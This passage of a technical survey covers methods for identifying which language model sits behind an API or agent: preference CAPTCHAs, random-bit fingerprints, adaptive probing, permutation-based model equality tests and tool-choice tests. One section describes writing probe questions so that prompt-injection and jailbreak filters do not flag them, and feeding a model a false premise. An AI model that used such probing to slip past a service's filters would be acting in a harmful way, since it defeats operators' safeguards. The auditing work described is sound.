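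*DistDNA* (2026) trains its rejection gate without any outside models. It temporarily removes one, two or four enrolled models from the database and treats them as unknown. Each removed model's closest rival stays in, so the gate has to learn to tell a true match from the most similar wrong one, as it must in use. With this gate, *DistDNA* accepted and correctly named more than twice as many targets as LLMmap's released detector did. The gate also made fewer errors of both kinds than a plain distance cut-off. The comparison with LLMmap doesn't isolate the gate's effect, though, because *DistDNA* also uses its own fingerprints and didn't retrain the older detector.

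### Setting a rejection threshold

The trade-off in rejection is easiest to see in a method with very accurate fingerprints. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) considers how a website might identify the language model behind a visiting AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks such as checking the weather. The agent may treat anything unrelated to its task as an attack, so the site can't question the model freely. Instead, the site presents multiple-choice questions as a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out automated visitors.

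The questions have no right answer, so the replies reveal each model's preferences. Asked 20 times to pick a colour of the rainbow, GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude-Sonnet-5 always chose blue, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Flash always chose red. The wording of a question strongly affects whether it separates models. When Yan and colleagues asked four models for the most iconic African animal, all four always chose the lion. When they asked for "one African animal", GPT-5.6-Luna always chose the giraffe, Claude-Sonnet-5 mostly the elephant, Gemini-3.7-Flash mostly the zebra, and Kimi-K2.6 still the lion.

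The list of options also affects how well a question tells models apart. When asked to choose a board-game token from a list of shapes, the same four models always chose the meeple, a small wooden figure. After it was removed, GPT-5.6-Luna nearly always chose the knight, Claude-Sonnet-5 the thimble, Gemini-3.7-Flash the cone and Kimi-K2.6 the car. Yan and colleagues therefore had another language model remove options over up to 12 rounds, keeping a change only if it improved at least two of three measures of how well the question separated models.

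The stored fingerprint is a table of how often each model picks each option. If a model picks option o in c of T trials, and the question has J options, the estimated probability is:

P(o) = (c + 1) / (T + J)

The added 1 keeps any probability from being zero. For example, with 50 trials and seven options, if a model answered "blue" 40 times, the method gives that answer a probability of 41/57, or about 72%. If another model never answered "blue", the probability is 1/57, or about 2%. A single answer of "blue" then favours the first model by a factor of 41, without ruling out the second. For each model, the method multiplies the probabilities of all the answers, in practice by adding their logarithms, and it returns the model with the highest total.

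With ten questions, this method identified the right model among 25 from ten families 99.0% of the time, and its lowest accuracy for any single model was 93.4%. But when the right model isn't in the database, choosing the model with the highest total is no safer than choosing the one at the shortest distance, because some model in the database always comes out best, even if it fits the answers poorly.

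To allow rejection, Yan and colleagues set a threshold by the share of known models that they were willing to reject by mistake: 1%, 5% or 10%. They used 40 of each model's 50 stored answers per question to build the fingerprint and the other ten to set the threshold. They then removed some of the 25 models from the database at random and, using 30 questions, measured how many of the removed models the method rejected:

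| Models enrolled | Models removed | Rejected at the 1% setting | At the 5% setting | At the 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 95.5% | 97.9% | 98.8% |
| 10 | 15 | 91.0% | 95.3% | 97.4% |
| 15 | 10 | 83.3% | 92.5% | 96.0% |
| 20 | 5 | 79.7% | 89.9% | 94.5% |

Each step to the right in the table detects more models that aren't enrolled, but names fewer enrolled models correctly. With 20 models enrolled, the share named correctly fell from 98.6% at the first setting to 94.7% at the second and 89.8% at the third. These figures are close to 99%, 95% and 90%, so nearly all the loss comes from the threshold rejecting enrolled models. The method very rarely mistook one enrolled model for another.

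In the table, rejection gets worse as the database grows, because an unenrolled model has more entries it could resemble. At the 1% setting, the share of unenrolled models that the test failed to reject rose from 4.5% with five enrolled models to 20.3% with 20. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to enroll every model, since a public database would need to hold hundreds.

Even so, the method's "unknown" answers are far more trustworthy than those in the earlier example. If one visitor in ten runs a model missing from the database, the results for 20 enrolled models at the 5% setting imply that the site would correctly reject about 90 of 1,000 visitors and wrongly reject at most 48. At least 65% of the rejections would then be correct.

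These results depend on the service querying the unknown model under much the same conditions as when it enrolled the known ones. Yan and colleagues also tested their method inside four real agents. One of them, OpenClaw, adds a notice that outside content is untrusted. There, the method recognised Claude-Sonnet-5 only 67.1% of the time with ten answers, but 96.5% of the time with 30.

The format of the questions had an even larger effect. When fingerprints were collected one question at a time but the site asked ten at once, mean accuracy after two groups of ten was 73%, and accuracy for at least one of the seven models was zero. Collecting fingerprints in the same format as the test restored mean accuracy to 99.7%. Extra answers in the first case and a matching format in the second restored identification among known models, but a rejection threshold set under one set of conditions could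 still reject known models under another.

### Recognising configurations as well as models

Richardeau and colleagues designed FLIPS to recognise a model together with its configuration, because a regulator can't assume that an audit of one configuration holds for others.

FLIPS asks a model for a sequence of 500 symbols drawn at random from two, which may be 0 and 1 or a pair of unrelated words such as "car" and "sun". Language models are bad at this because they strongly favour one symbol at most steps, so the sequence reflects the model and its settings more than chance. FLIPS converts the sequence to bits and describes it with 57 statistics. Of these, 31 come from a standard set of tests for random-number generators published by NIST, the US standards agency. Others include how often a 1 follows two 0s.

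A classifier learns these statistics from 300 sequences per configuration. To identify a service, FLIPS combines the classifier's predictions on 32 new sequences. It first selects the most likely base model, then uses a second classifier, trained only on that model's configurations, to choose among them.

The database held 237 configurations of 25 open-weight models. Each model appeared at four temperatures without a system prompt, and at temperature 1 with four system prompts. Four models also appeared in two quantized forms, and five had versions with weights edited to disable refusals. FLIPS identified the right configuration 77% of the time. Richardeau and colleagues also retrained LLMmap on the same configurations, and its accuracy never exceeded 33.4%. This is unsurprising, since LLMmap's questions were chosen to give stable answers across the settings that FLIPS is designed to detect.

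The first version of the FLIPS paper reported 96.2% accuracy from eight queries, but a data leak had inflated the figure. Some of the NIST tests give no result on certain sequences, and the code filled each gap with the average for that configuration, computed before the data was split into training and test sets. The same filler value therefore appeared in both sets and identified the configuration. Three outside researchers reported the error, and without the leak the original method scored 24.6%. Richardeau and colleagues then improved the method, which now reaches 60.1% from eight queries. A classifier can learn from any accidental trace of the correct label, so near-perfect accuracy on a private benchmark deserves some suspicion until outsiders have run the code.

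FLIPS's remaining mistakes are mostly small. It named the wrong base model about 1% as often as a random guess would, but got the system prompt wrong 25% as often. The two hardest system prompts to recognise were identical except that one told the model it was speaking with a conservative person and the other with a liberal person. FLIPS recognised each of these a little more than half the time, compared with 86% for a prompt that told the model to be harmful. Models quantized to 8 bits were harder to recognise than those quantized to 4 bits, which is consistent with 8-bit storage changing the probabilities less.

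FLIPS was much less successful at rejecting unknown configurations. When 10% of the configurations were missing from the database, it flagged 41.1% of the samples from them, and 22.9% of all its flags were correct. That is better than flagging samples at random, which would have been right 9.6% of the time.

A missing configuration is hard to reject when similar ones remain in the database. Suppose the missing configuration is a Qwen model at temperature 0.6. The same model at 0.4 and 0.8 is probably still enrolled, and its sequences look almost the same. The nearest entry is then very close, as it would be for a true match, so neither a distance nor a confidence score gives much reason to reject it. For 90.9% of the unseen samples, FLIPS picked a configuration that differed from the true one in a single attribute, such as the temperature or the system prompt.

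Richardeau and colleagues checked this explanation by also removing the near neighbours of every missing configuration. A random unseen sample then got a higher "unseen" score than a random known one 85% of the time, up from 69%, where 50% would be chance. When a database divides models into finer units, each entry has more near neighbours, so a missing entry looks more like a present one. Yan and colleagues faced an easier problem because they removed all of a model's entries together.

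Whether these near misses matter depends on the tester's purpose. Someone who only wants to know the base model can ignore most of them, because the neighbour that FLIPS returns usually has the same base model. For the regulator, a neighbour can be worse than no answer, because the regulator would apply one configuration's audit results to another that nobody has audited.

### Adapting the questions to the service

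All of these databases rely on fixed questions, which a service may refuse to answer. Li and colleagues checked LLMmap's eight questions against three commonly used filters. A filter for prompt injection flagged three of them, and one for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) flagged four. The third, which blocks questions unrelated to the service, flagged 133 of 144 attempts across 18 kinds of assistant. If a filter answers in place of the model, the tester gets information about the filter instead of the model.

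The AdaptPrint method has an auxiliary language model write a realistic question for each service. For a shopping assistant, one question describes a couple with different tastes in coffee and asks which of two espresso machines they should buy. The question should require judgement, so that competent models don't all give the same answer. One filter flagged only 3 of 54 questions written this way as off-topic, and the other two filters flagged none of those they checked.

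AdaptPrint then compares the service with each candidate model in three ways:

1. In direct probing, each candidate answers the same question, and AdaptPrint compares its reply with the service's.
2. In continuation probing, AdaptPrint cuts the service's reply short and tells the candidate that this was its own earlier answer, interrupted by a network problem. The candidate continues the text, and AdaptPrint compares the continuation with what the service actually wrote next. It does this from three different points in the middle half of the reply and keeps the two best scores.
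3. In follow-up probing, the auxiliary model writes a natural second question about something in the service's reply. The service and the candidates all answer it, and the candidates see the earlier exchange first.

The second and third comparisons address the hidden system prompt. The tester can't copy the prompt, but the prompt affects the tone, length and choice of subject of the service's reply. Giving a candidate a long stretch of that reply therefore puts it in nearly the same situation as the model behind the service. In a small preliminary test with four open-weight models, each generally assigned higher probabilities to its own replies than the other three did.

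AdaptPrint scores each comparison by giving equal weight to similarity of meaning, as measured by an embedding model, and shared wording. For the wording, it counts the short word sequences that appear in both texts and divides by the number that appear in either. This penalises a candidate that writes much more than the service did. Xiaomi's mimo-v2.5, which often does, was the hardest model to identify.

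With three initial questions per service, AdaptPrint ranked the right model first among 27 candidates in 80.6% of cases. In the same test, LLMmap scored 36.6%, and the best older method, by Shao and colleagues, scored 48.1%. Direct probing alone reached 61.6%, so more than half of the lead over LLMmap came before AdaptPrint used the service's replies. Relevant questions and a different way of scoring answers probably account for much of that gain. The two reply-based comparisons added the other 19 percentage points. In a live trial on a programming chatbot whose model was publicly disclosed, AdaptPrint correctly identified GPT-4o mini from two queries.

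This approach uses different questions for each service, so the tester has no stored fingerprints to compare against and must query every candidate again. With three initial questions, the tester sends six queries to the service and 405 to the 27 candidates, at a total cost of about four cents. The tester also needs working access to every candidate, so a model that its maker has withdrawn can no longer be a candidate. The method assumes that the same model answers throughout the conversation, which may not be true of a service that sends different requests to different models.

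AdaptPrint can also reject every candidate. Like Pasquini and colleagues, Li and colleagues found that a single cut-off on the raw score was unreliable, because some services score low even against the right model. They look instead at the lead of the best candidate over the second best, and accept the best only if:

score of first − score of second ≥ τ

A higher τ rejected more wrong candidates when the true model was missing from the list, but it also rejected more correct answers when the true model was present. A lead of about 0.01 gave a reasonable balance.

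A rule that accepts the top candidate only when it scores well above the second depends heavily on which related models are on the list. If the list includes two nearly identical versions of the true model, they will score almost the same, and the rule will tend to reject a correct answer. If the true model is missing but exactly one close relative is present, that relative may lead by a wide margin, and the rule will wrongly accept it.

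## How does a permutation test check that two endpoints serve the same model?

Model Equality Testing, the method of Gao and colleagues, checks a claim about which model an endpoint serves without needing a database of other models. The tester collects two sets of replies to the same prompts, one from a trusted reference and one from the suspect endpoint, and measures how different they are. The tester then repeatedly pools the replies and splits them at random into two new sets, to estimate how much two sets from a single model would differ. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the random ones, the endpoints probably behave differently.

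The reference can even be the suspect endpoint itself at an earlier date, in which case the same test detects unannounced changes.

### What the test compares

The tester picks m prompts and a maximum reply length, then collects N prompt-and-reply pairs from each endpoint. If π(x) is the probability of choosing prompt x, and P and Q are the reply distributions of the reference and the suspect, the null hypothesis is:

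H₀: π(x)P(y | x) = π(x)Q(y | x) for every prompt x and reply y

So H₀ requires the two endpoints to give every possible reply with the same probability, but only on the chosen prompts. A model altered only in its answers to medical questions would satisfy H₀ if none of the prompts were about medicine.

Many audits of APIs instead compare benchmark scores at temperature 0. Gao and colleagues point out that this checks only the most likely reply. If the reference answers "Paris" with probability 95% and the suspect does so with probability 55%, both get the question right at temperature 0, but a user who samples at temperature 1 will get "Paris" much less often from the suspect.

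The tester can't estimate all these probabilities by counting. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so 25 prompts with replies of 50 tokens allow more than 10²⁵⁶ different prompt-reply pairs, and a typical test collects 250 from each endpoint. Almost every possible reply will be missing from both samples. The test therefore measures how similar the collected replies are to one another.

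### The maximum mean discrepancy

One way to compare two endpoints is to score every reply by some rule, such as its number of commas, and compare the average scores. If the reply distributions are equal, the averages agree in the long run under any rule. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest gap in average score that any rule from a chosen family can produce. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues developed MMD into a general test in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2012).

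Nobody has to search through the rules one by one. For suitable families, the squared MMD depends only on a kernel, which is a function k that gives the similarity of two replies:

MMD² = E[k(r, r′)] + E[k(s, s′)] − 2E[k(r, s)]

Here r and r′ are independent replies from the reference, and s and s′ are independent replies from the suspect. The formula adds the average similarity within each endpoint and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If the two distributions are equal, all three averages are equal and the result is zero.

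With n replies from each endpoint, the estimate is:

T = [Σ k(rᵢ, rⱼ) + Σ k(sᵢ, sⱼ)] / (n(n − 1)) − 2 Σ k(rᵢ, sⱼ) / n²

The sums within an endpoint run over pairs with i ≠ j, which leaves out each reply's comparison with itself. Those comparisons would always be perfect matches and would make each endpoint's replies look more alike than they are. The estimate is correct on average, but it can fall below zero when replies happen to resemble those from the other endpoint more than those from their own.

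Gao and colleagues set the similarity between replies to different prompts to zero, so the test never compares a continuation of a text about a bank with a continuation of a text about horror films.

### What each kernel can miss

The exact-match kernel gives 1 if two replies are identical and 0 otherwise. The squared MMD is then the sum of (P(y) − Q(y))² over all replies, so any difference between the two distributions makes it positive, and the test will detect it given enough data. That can take a lot of data when replies are long. Two long replies from the same model are almost never identical, so nearly every comparison gives 0, whether the replies come from the same endpoint or different ones. On 50-token continuations of Wikipedia passages, a test with this kernel flagged a 4-bit copy of the reference in only 5% of trials. It did much better on programming problems (77%), where models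 often write the same code twice.

The all-substrings kernel gives partial credit by counting every run of consecutive tokens that two replies share, so "the red car" and "a red car" score 3, for "red", "car" and "red car". In principle it too can detect any difference, but it is slow to compute. In the experiments it also needed more replies than the Hamming kernel to detect the same alterations, perhaps because most shared runs are commonplace.

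The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two replies have the same token, so "the red car" and "the red van" score 2. It was the most sensitive of the three kernels in most experiments, but it ignores which words occur together. Suppose the reference answers "red car" half the time and "blue van" half the time, while the suspect answers "red van" half the time and "blue car" half the time. Each position has the same word frequencies at both endpoints, so the Hamming MMD is exactly zero and no amount of data will reveal the difference, although the exact-match kernel would detect it quickly.

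The Hamming kernel can also exaggerate small differences. An extra word at the start of a reply shifts everything after it, so two nearly identical texts match almost nowhere. This is one reason the test raises false alarms when a provider adds a system prompt. An edit-distance kernel is less affected by such shifts because it counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one reply into the other. However, in tests by Gao and colleagues, it detected a 4-bit copy of Llama 3 8B in 15% of trials, compared with 93% for the Hamming kernel.

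### Shuffling the labels

Suppose a tester asks both endpoints for a random number, four times each. The reference answers 42, 42, 42 and 37. The suspect answers 47, 47, 47 and 37. With the exact-match kernel, 3 of the 6 distinct pairs of reference answers match, as do 3 of the 6 suspect pairs. Of the 16 pairs that take one answer from each endpoint, only the two 37s match. The statistic is:

T = 3/6 + 3/6 − 2 × 1/16 = 0.875

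On its own this number means little. To find out how unusual it is, the tester puts all eight answers in one pool and considers every way of labelling four of them "reference" and the other four "suspect". There are 70 ways, and they produce only four different values:

| One pile | Other pile | Statistic | Relabelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42, 42, 42, 37 | 47, 47, 47, 37 | 0.875 | 4 |
| 42, 42, 42, 47 (or 47, 47, 47, 42) | The rest | 0.583 | 12 |
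| 42, 42, 47, 47 | 42, 47, 37, 37 | 0 | 18 |
| 42, 42, 47, 37 | 42, 47, 47, 37 | −0.292 | 36 |

Four of the 70 relabelings reach 0.875: the original, and the three made by swapping the two 37s, swapping the endpoints' names, or doing both. The p-value is therefore 4/70, or about 0.057, so four answers from each endpoint are too few here to reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that both serve the same model, even though one favours 42 and the other 47.

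### Why shuffling limits false alarms

If both endpoints serve the same model under the same conditions, the labels are unrelated to the answers. Given the eight answers, each of the 70 labelings was therefore equally likely, a property statisticians call exchangeability. The observed statistic is then a random pick from the 70 values, so it has at most a 5% chance of being in the top 5%.

This argument holds for any kernel and any model. A badly chosen kernel makes the test miss substitutions, but it can't raise the false-alarm rate above the chosen level.

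*Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2014) proves the guarantee for the usual case, where there are too many relabelings to list and the tester draws some at random. It also notes that repeated values can make a permutation test stricter than necessary. The example is an extreme case, because the smallest p-value this pool of answers can produce is 0.057, so a test at the 5% level could never reject.

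The test is not valid if the tester uses only "balanced" relabelings, in which each new pile takes exactly two answers from each endpoint. These may seem fairer, but they leave out the arrangements closest to the original, which are the most likely to look extreme. The example has 36 balanced relabelings, and none gives a statistic above zero. Counting the original arrangement as well, the p-value would be 1/37, or 0.027, and the tester would report a substitution on evidence that would be insufficient in a valid test. Hemerik and Goeman warn against balanced shuffles for this reason.

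If the tester collects exactly ten replies to each prompt from each endpoint, the endpoint labels are exchangeable only among replies to the same prompt, so the tester should shuffle labels only within each prompt.

### The smallest possible p-value

The number of relabelings limits how strong the evidence can look. With n replies from each endpoint there are C(2n, n) ways to divide them, and swapping the two piles leaves the MMD unchanged, so at least two relabelings always reach the observed value. The smallest possible p-value is:

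p_min = 2 / C(2n, n)

| Replies per endpoint | Relabelings | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.100 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |

With three replies from each endpoint, even a suspect that answers in Latin passes at the 5% level.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) met this limit in *Ventor-QTest*. They measured how far a provider's version of a DeepSeek model strays from the official one in two ways, one using only the text of repeated replies and the other using the token probabilities that some providers return. Over 12 prompts and three provider routes, the two measures had a correlation of 0.971. To test whether chance could explain this, they shuffled the labels of the routes. The 12 measurements from each route share that route's peculiarities, so their labels had to move together, which left only 3! = 6 arrangements. The real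 arrangement gave the highest correlation of the six, so the p-value was 1/6, or 0.167. Wu and colleagues call the result "descriptive rather than confirmatory". More prompts would still have left six arrangements, but a fourth route would have allowed 24 and a p-value as low as 0.042.

With 250 replies from each endpoint, the number of relabelings is astronomical, and the limit comes from how many of them the tester draws. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, recommend a simple formula. If b of B random shuffles reach the observed statistic, then:

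p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

The added 1 counts the original arrangement. Without it, a test with 100 shuffles would give about one honest endpoint in 101 a p-value of exactly zero, which would stay significant after any correction for multiple tests. With it, the smallest possible p-value for 100 shuffles is 0.0099. *Beyond QA Matching* reproduces a version of the test that uses 100 shuffles. This does no harm there, because the paper uses the MMD only to rank models by distance. But an auditor who had split a 1% level across three sets of prompts would need p-values below 0.0033, which would require about 300 shuffles.

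### Simulating the null instead

In most of their experiments, Gao and colleagues drew two fresh samples from the reference model instead of shuffling the existing ones, and computed the MMD between them. They repeated this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these simulated values that are at least as large as the observed one.

The two procedures can give different results. In the example with random numbers, suppose the tester knows that the reference answers 42 75% of the time and 37 the other 25%. Two samples of four answers from that distribution give a statistic of at least 0.875 in about 3.5% of cases. The simulated p-value is therefore 0.035, and the tester rejects the null hypothesis, which the shuffling test did not reject at 0.057. The simulation is more sensitive because it uses the known reference distribution, but four answers are far too few to establish that distribution.

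Simulation requires many extra replies, so it suits a tester who can run the model's weights. Gao and colleagues generated 15,000 replies per prompt from each full-precision model, and could then reuse one simulated distribution for every suspect endpoint tested with the same sample size. Shuffling needs only the two sets of replies being compared, so it suits a tester whose reference is a paid API. When Gao and colleagues repeated some of their experiments on two of the models with 100 shuffles, the detection rates were similar to those from simulation.

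Simulation also requires assuming that the probabilities the reference API reports are exact. Wu and colleagues simulate 20,000 samples from these probabilities, and warn that any error or drift in the reference can make their p-values look stronger than they should.

### How well the test detects altered models

In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues compared full-precision models with altered copies. They asked the models to continue 25 Wikipedia passages of 100 characters, in five languages, at temperature 1 and for up to 50 tokens. Each test used 250 replies from each model, an average of ten per passage. With the Hamming kernel and a 5% significance level, the median detection rate across the alterations was 77.4%.

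The median hides a very wide spread. The table gives detection rates for eight models, and its last column gives the false-alarm rate when the full-precision model faced itself:

| Model | Watermarked | 4-bit | 8-bit | Unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
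| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| OLMo 7B | 47% | 99% | 36% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 75% | 63% | 24% | 6% |

The test rarely distinguished the 8-bit copy of Gemma 2 from the original, and it did only slightly better with the 4-bit copy. It detected the 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B most of the time, but almost never detected the 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B. A pass is therefore stronger evidence for some models than for others, and a tester who can run the weights should measure the detection rate for the claimed model before relying on a pass.

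The test was also weak at detecting 16-bit copies of 32-bit models. Its detection rate rose only slowly as the number of replies per prompt increased to 100, whereas some tests without the Hamming kernel detected the same change reliably once they had enough replies. The distributions therefore differ, but mostly in ways that the Hamming kernel doesn't capture. Few customers would mind this substitution, since 16-bit is a commonly accepted precision for serving these models.

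How often the test detects a difference can depend as much on the prompts as on the model. The test detected an 8-bit copy in 11% of trials when it used only English passages, but in every trial when it used only French or Spanish passages. Using more prompts also improved detection if the number of replies grew in proportion.

These figures come from comparing tokens. An API usually returns plain text, and different models divide text into different tokens, so a practical audit compares characters. For Llama 3 8B, this lowered the detection rate from 93% to 38% for the 4-bit copy and from 79% to 30% for the 8-bit copy. Collecting five times as many replies raised both rates above 95%, for less than $5 per audit.

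The rules for a public audit reduce the test's sensitivity further. Before auditing commercial endpoints, Gao and colleagues measured what their full procedure would detect, which used a 1% significance level, two acceptable references and a correction for testing three sets of prompts. It flagged the 4-bit copies of all four Llama models every time, but it never flagged the 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B and flagged the 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B in only 12% of trials. An endpoint that passed the audit could therefore easily have been serving either of these 8-bit copies.

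Light fine-tuning was easier to detect. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples at a very low learning rate. After one pass through the data (42 training steps), the test detected the change more than half the time. This held even when the examples were code and the test prompts were Wikipedia passages, so a little training on one subject evidently changes a model's wording on others. The test detected replacement with a model from another family 100% of the time, but it missed some swaps within the Llama family.

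An endpoint that swaps the model only some of the time is much harder to catch. If a fraction ε of replies comes from a substitute R and the rest from the reference model P, then:

MMD²(P, Q) = ε² × MMD²(P, R)

If a relay sends 20% of requests to the substitute, the squared distance is therefore only 4% of what a complete swap would produce. Cai and colleagues tested this kind of mixing and found that the test did no better than chance when 20% of requests went to the substitute.

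Comparing distributions also takes more tokens than necessary to detect a modified model when the provider is willing to cooperate. In *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), the provider and the verifier use the same random seed, so an honest provider's tokens are almost completely determined in advance. More than 98% of tokens then match exactly, and 300 tokens are enough to separate a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly. The Wikipedia test uses up to 12,500 tokens from each endpoint. But the shared-seed method requires the provider to use the seed and the verifier to be able to run the model, while Model Equality Testing needs only the provider's replies.

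### Conditions for a fair comparison

The null hypothesis covers everything that shapes the replies, so the tester has to match everything except the identity of the model.

The two endpoints must use the same temperature, maximum reply length and limits on which tokens the software may sample. Temperature matters most. When Gao and colleagues compared a model at temperature 1 with the same model at 0.5 or 1.5, the test flagged the difference in at least 97% of trials, a higher rate than for most quantized copies. A relay that ignores the requested temperature will therefore fail the test even if it serves the right weights.

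The temperature should also be well above zero. Near zero, an endpoint gives almost the same reply every time, so ten replies to a prompt contain little more information than one. And if two tokens are nearly tied, small numerical differences between the endpoints' hardware can break the tie differently, so that every reply from one endpoint differs from every reply from the other even though both serve the same model.

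The reference model needs the same prompt format as the suspect endpoint. Chat models receive the user's message inside a template, which adds markers and sometimes other text. The default template for Llama 3.1 inserts the current date. Gao and colleagues noticed that the prompt lengths reported by the APIs matched the older Llama 3 template instead, so they used that one to generate their reference replies. With the newer template, only the reference prompts would have included the date.

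The replies must be independent. Some providers save money by caching, which means reusing a stored reply when a similar request arrives. If the test counts ten copies of one cached reply as ten separate draws, the model appears to always give the same answer. Wu and colleagues note that independence can also fail because of batching or session routing, which sends all of one customer's requests to the same machine. If replies within a session are related, the tester can shuffle whole sessions instead of individual replies, but three sessions per endpoint allow only 20 relabelings, so the smallest possible p-value is again 0.1.

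Finally, both endpoints should stay the same while the tester collects replies. Gao and colleagues aimed to finish collecting from each endpoint within 24 hours, but rate limits and failed requests sometimes stretched this to several days. If an endpoint's model were updated during that time, its sample would mix replies from two models.

### Comparing tool choices instead of text

Much of the difficulty so far comes from comparing long texts. *AgentProv* avoids this by applying a two-sample test to the model's choice of tool, which has only a handful of possible values. Many models can now call tools, such as a function that adds an event to a calendar. Some services return only the tool call, so tests that compare wording can't be used on them.

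One prompt asks the model to schedule a team meeting and offers four tools with identical descriptions, named create_event, schedule_meeting, add_event and book_calendar_event. Any of them would work, so the choice shows which the model tends to pick. The software shuffles the order of the tools for every request, because a model might tend to pick the first one listed. It also records when a model calls no tool or writes a call that doesn't parse, and counts these as two more possible choices.

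The full test uses 20 such prompts with 50 requests each. With so few possible choices, identical replies are common, and the exact-match kernel becomes practical. The statistic reduces to the squared distance between two tables of frequencies:

T = Σ (share of choice a at the reference − share of choice a at the suspect)²

The sum covers all choices on all prompts, and each share is a fraction of the 1,000 requests. Unlike the estimate in the random-number example, this one counts each reply as matching itself, so it is slightly positive even for identical models. This excess doesn't cause false alarms, because the shuffled values contain it too. The software shuffles the labels within each prompt 1,000 times and rejects the hypothesis that the models are the same if the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones.

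Among 36 open-weight models, the test separated all 630 pairs of different models and gave no false positives when comparing a model with itself. Repeating each prompt mattered more than having many prompts. The test separated 99% of the pairs with 10 prompts sent 25 times each (250 requests), but only 69% with 60 prompts sent 5 times each (300 requests).

It is less clear why models differ so much in their choices. *AgentProv* attributes the differences to habits that models pick up from the tool names and formats in their training data. But the test still separated all 66 pairs in a group of 12 models when random neutral strings replaced all the tool names, so familiar names can't be the whole explanation. Differences in how the models read the tool descriptions, or in how often they call no tool, might account for the rest.

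With a coarser signal, the test also misses more differences between models. It accepted 8-bit copies of both models the researchers quantized, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. It rejected a 4-bit copy of Llama but accepted one of Qwen, while the text-based test rejected both 4-bit copies.

Replacing the model on only some requests shrinks this statistic just as it shrinks the text-based one. The statistic was 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ when GPT-4o mini replaced GPT-4o on every request, compared with 0.75 × 10⁻⁵ for GPT-4o against itself. When GPT-4o mini answered half the requests, the statistic was 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, close to the value of about 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ predicted by the ε² rule, and the endpoint passed the test.

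A provider could also train a cheap model to imitate the expensive one's choices. A small Qwen model trained on a larger model's tool calls for 48 prompts passed the test on those prompts (p = 1.00) but failed on 12 new ones (p = 0.013). An auditor who expects such imitation should keep some prompts private and replace them regularly.

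## Why can a model's "random" answers identify it?

Language models have strong and stable preferences even when there is no right answer, as when they choose between equivalent tools or name a random number. When Bruckner sent four models the prompt "Name a random number between 1 and 100" 30 times each, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Claude Sonnet 5 mostly chose 47, Llama 3.3 mostly chose 53, and GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57.

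### Where the preferences come from

To choose fairly among 100 numbers, a model would have to give each one a probability of 1%, and the sampling software would then pick one according to those probabilities. Models don't do this even when the prompt asks for it. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose one of four servers to inspect, and told it to make each equally likely so that an attacker couldn't exploit the pattern. Over 1,024 separate requests, it chose server C 70% of the time and server B 30%, and almost never chose the other two.

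The model can't balance its choices over many requests, because the prompt doesn't include its earlier answers. The prompt is the same each time, so the model assigns the same probabilities and its answers are skewed in the same way. When Gu and colleagues put all the earlier answers into the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro came reasonably close to an even spread of digits.

Much of the skew comes from instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor (a base model) into a chat assistant. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated the probability of every number from the weights of open models, which avoids sampling error. Tuning made the distribution less even in all 15 pairs of base and tuned models. Gu and colleagues report that, for single digits, the base version of OLMo 3 7B gave no digit more than 14%, while the tuned version gave 69% to 3.

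Tuned models avoid round numbers and the two ends of the range, and most favour 7 when asked for a number between 1 and 10. For wider ranges, Ansari found that no number was the favourite in more than 42% of the tuned set-ups. Models can therefore differ more when a question has more possible answers.

One-word answers also make the distribution easy to estimate. Long replies almost never repeat, but a random number from 1 to 100 has only a hundred possible values, and models use far fewer. In Bruckner's data, the most common answer to a question typically made up 71% of a model's replies. The median entropy was 1 bit, the same as a fair coin flip, compared with 6.64 bits for a fair draw from 100 numbers. A few dozen replies are enough to show such a lopsided distribution.

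### Comparing two sets of answers

*One Token Is Enough* uses these preferences to test whether two models are the same. Bruckner uses ten tasks: a random number up to 10, another up to 100, a random letter, word, colour, animal and city, a coin flip, and the model's favourite number and colour. Asking each in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic gives 40 questions, called cells.

To enrol a model, the tester sends each question to a trusted endpoint 30 times, or 15 times for the most expensive models. The temperature is 1, a system prompt demands a one-word answer, and reasoning is switched off. Software merges different ways of writing the same answer, such as Chinese and Latin numerals, and counts how often each answer occurs. The tester then puts the same questions to the suspect endpoint and compares the two sets of frequencies, P and Q, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

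JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(a) log₂[P(a)/M(a)] + ½ Σ Q(a) log₂[Q(a)/M(a)]

The sums run over all answers a, and M(a) is the average of P(a) and Q(a). The divergence is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the two endpoints have no answer in common. If someone picks one of the two endpoints by a coin flip and reveals a single answer from it, the divergence is the average information, in bits, that this answer gives about which endpoint it came from.

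Take the earlier example in which the reference answers 42 three times and 37 once, and the suspect answers 47 three times and 37 once:

| Answer | P | Q | M | P log₂(P/M) | Q log₂(Q/M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 47 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.75 |
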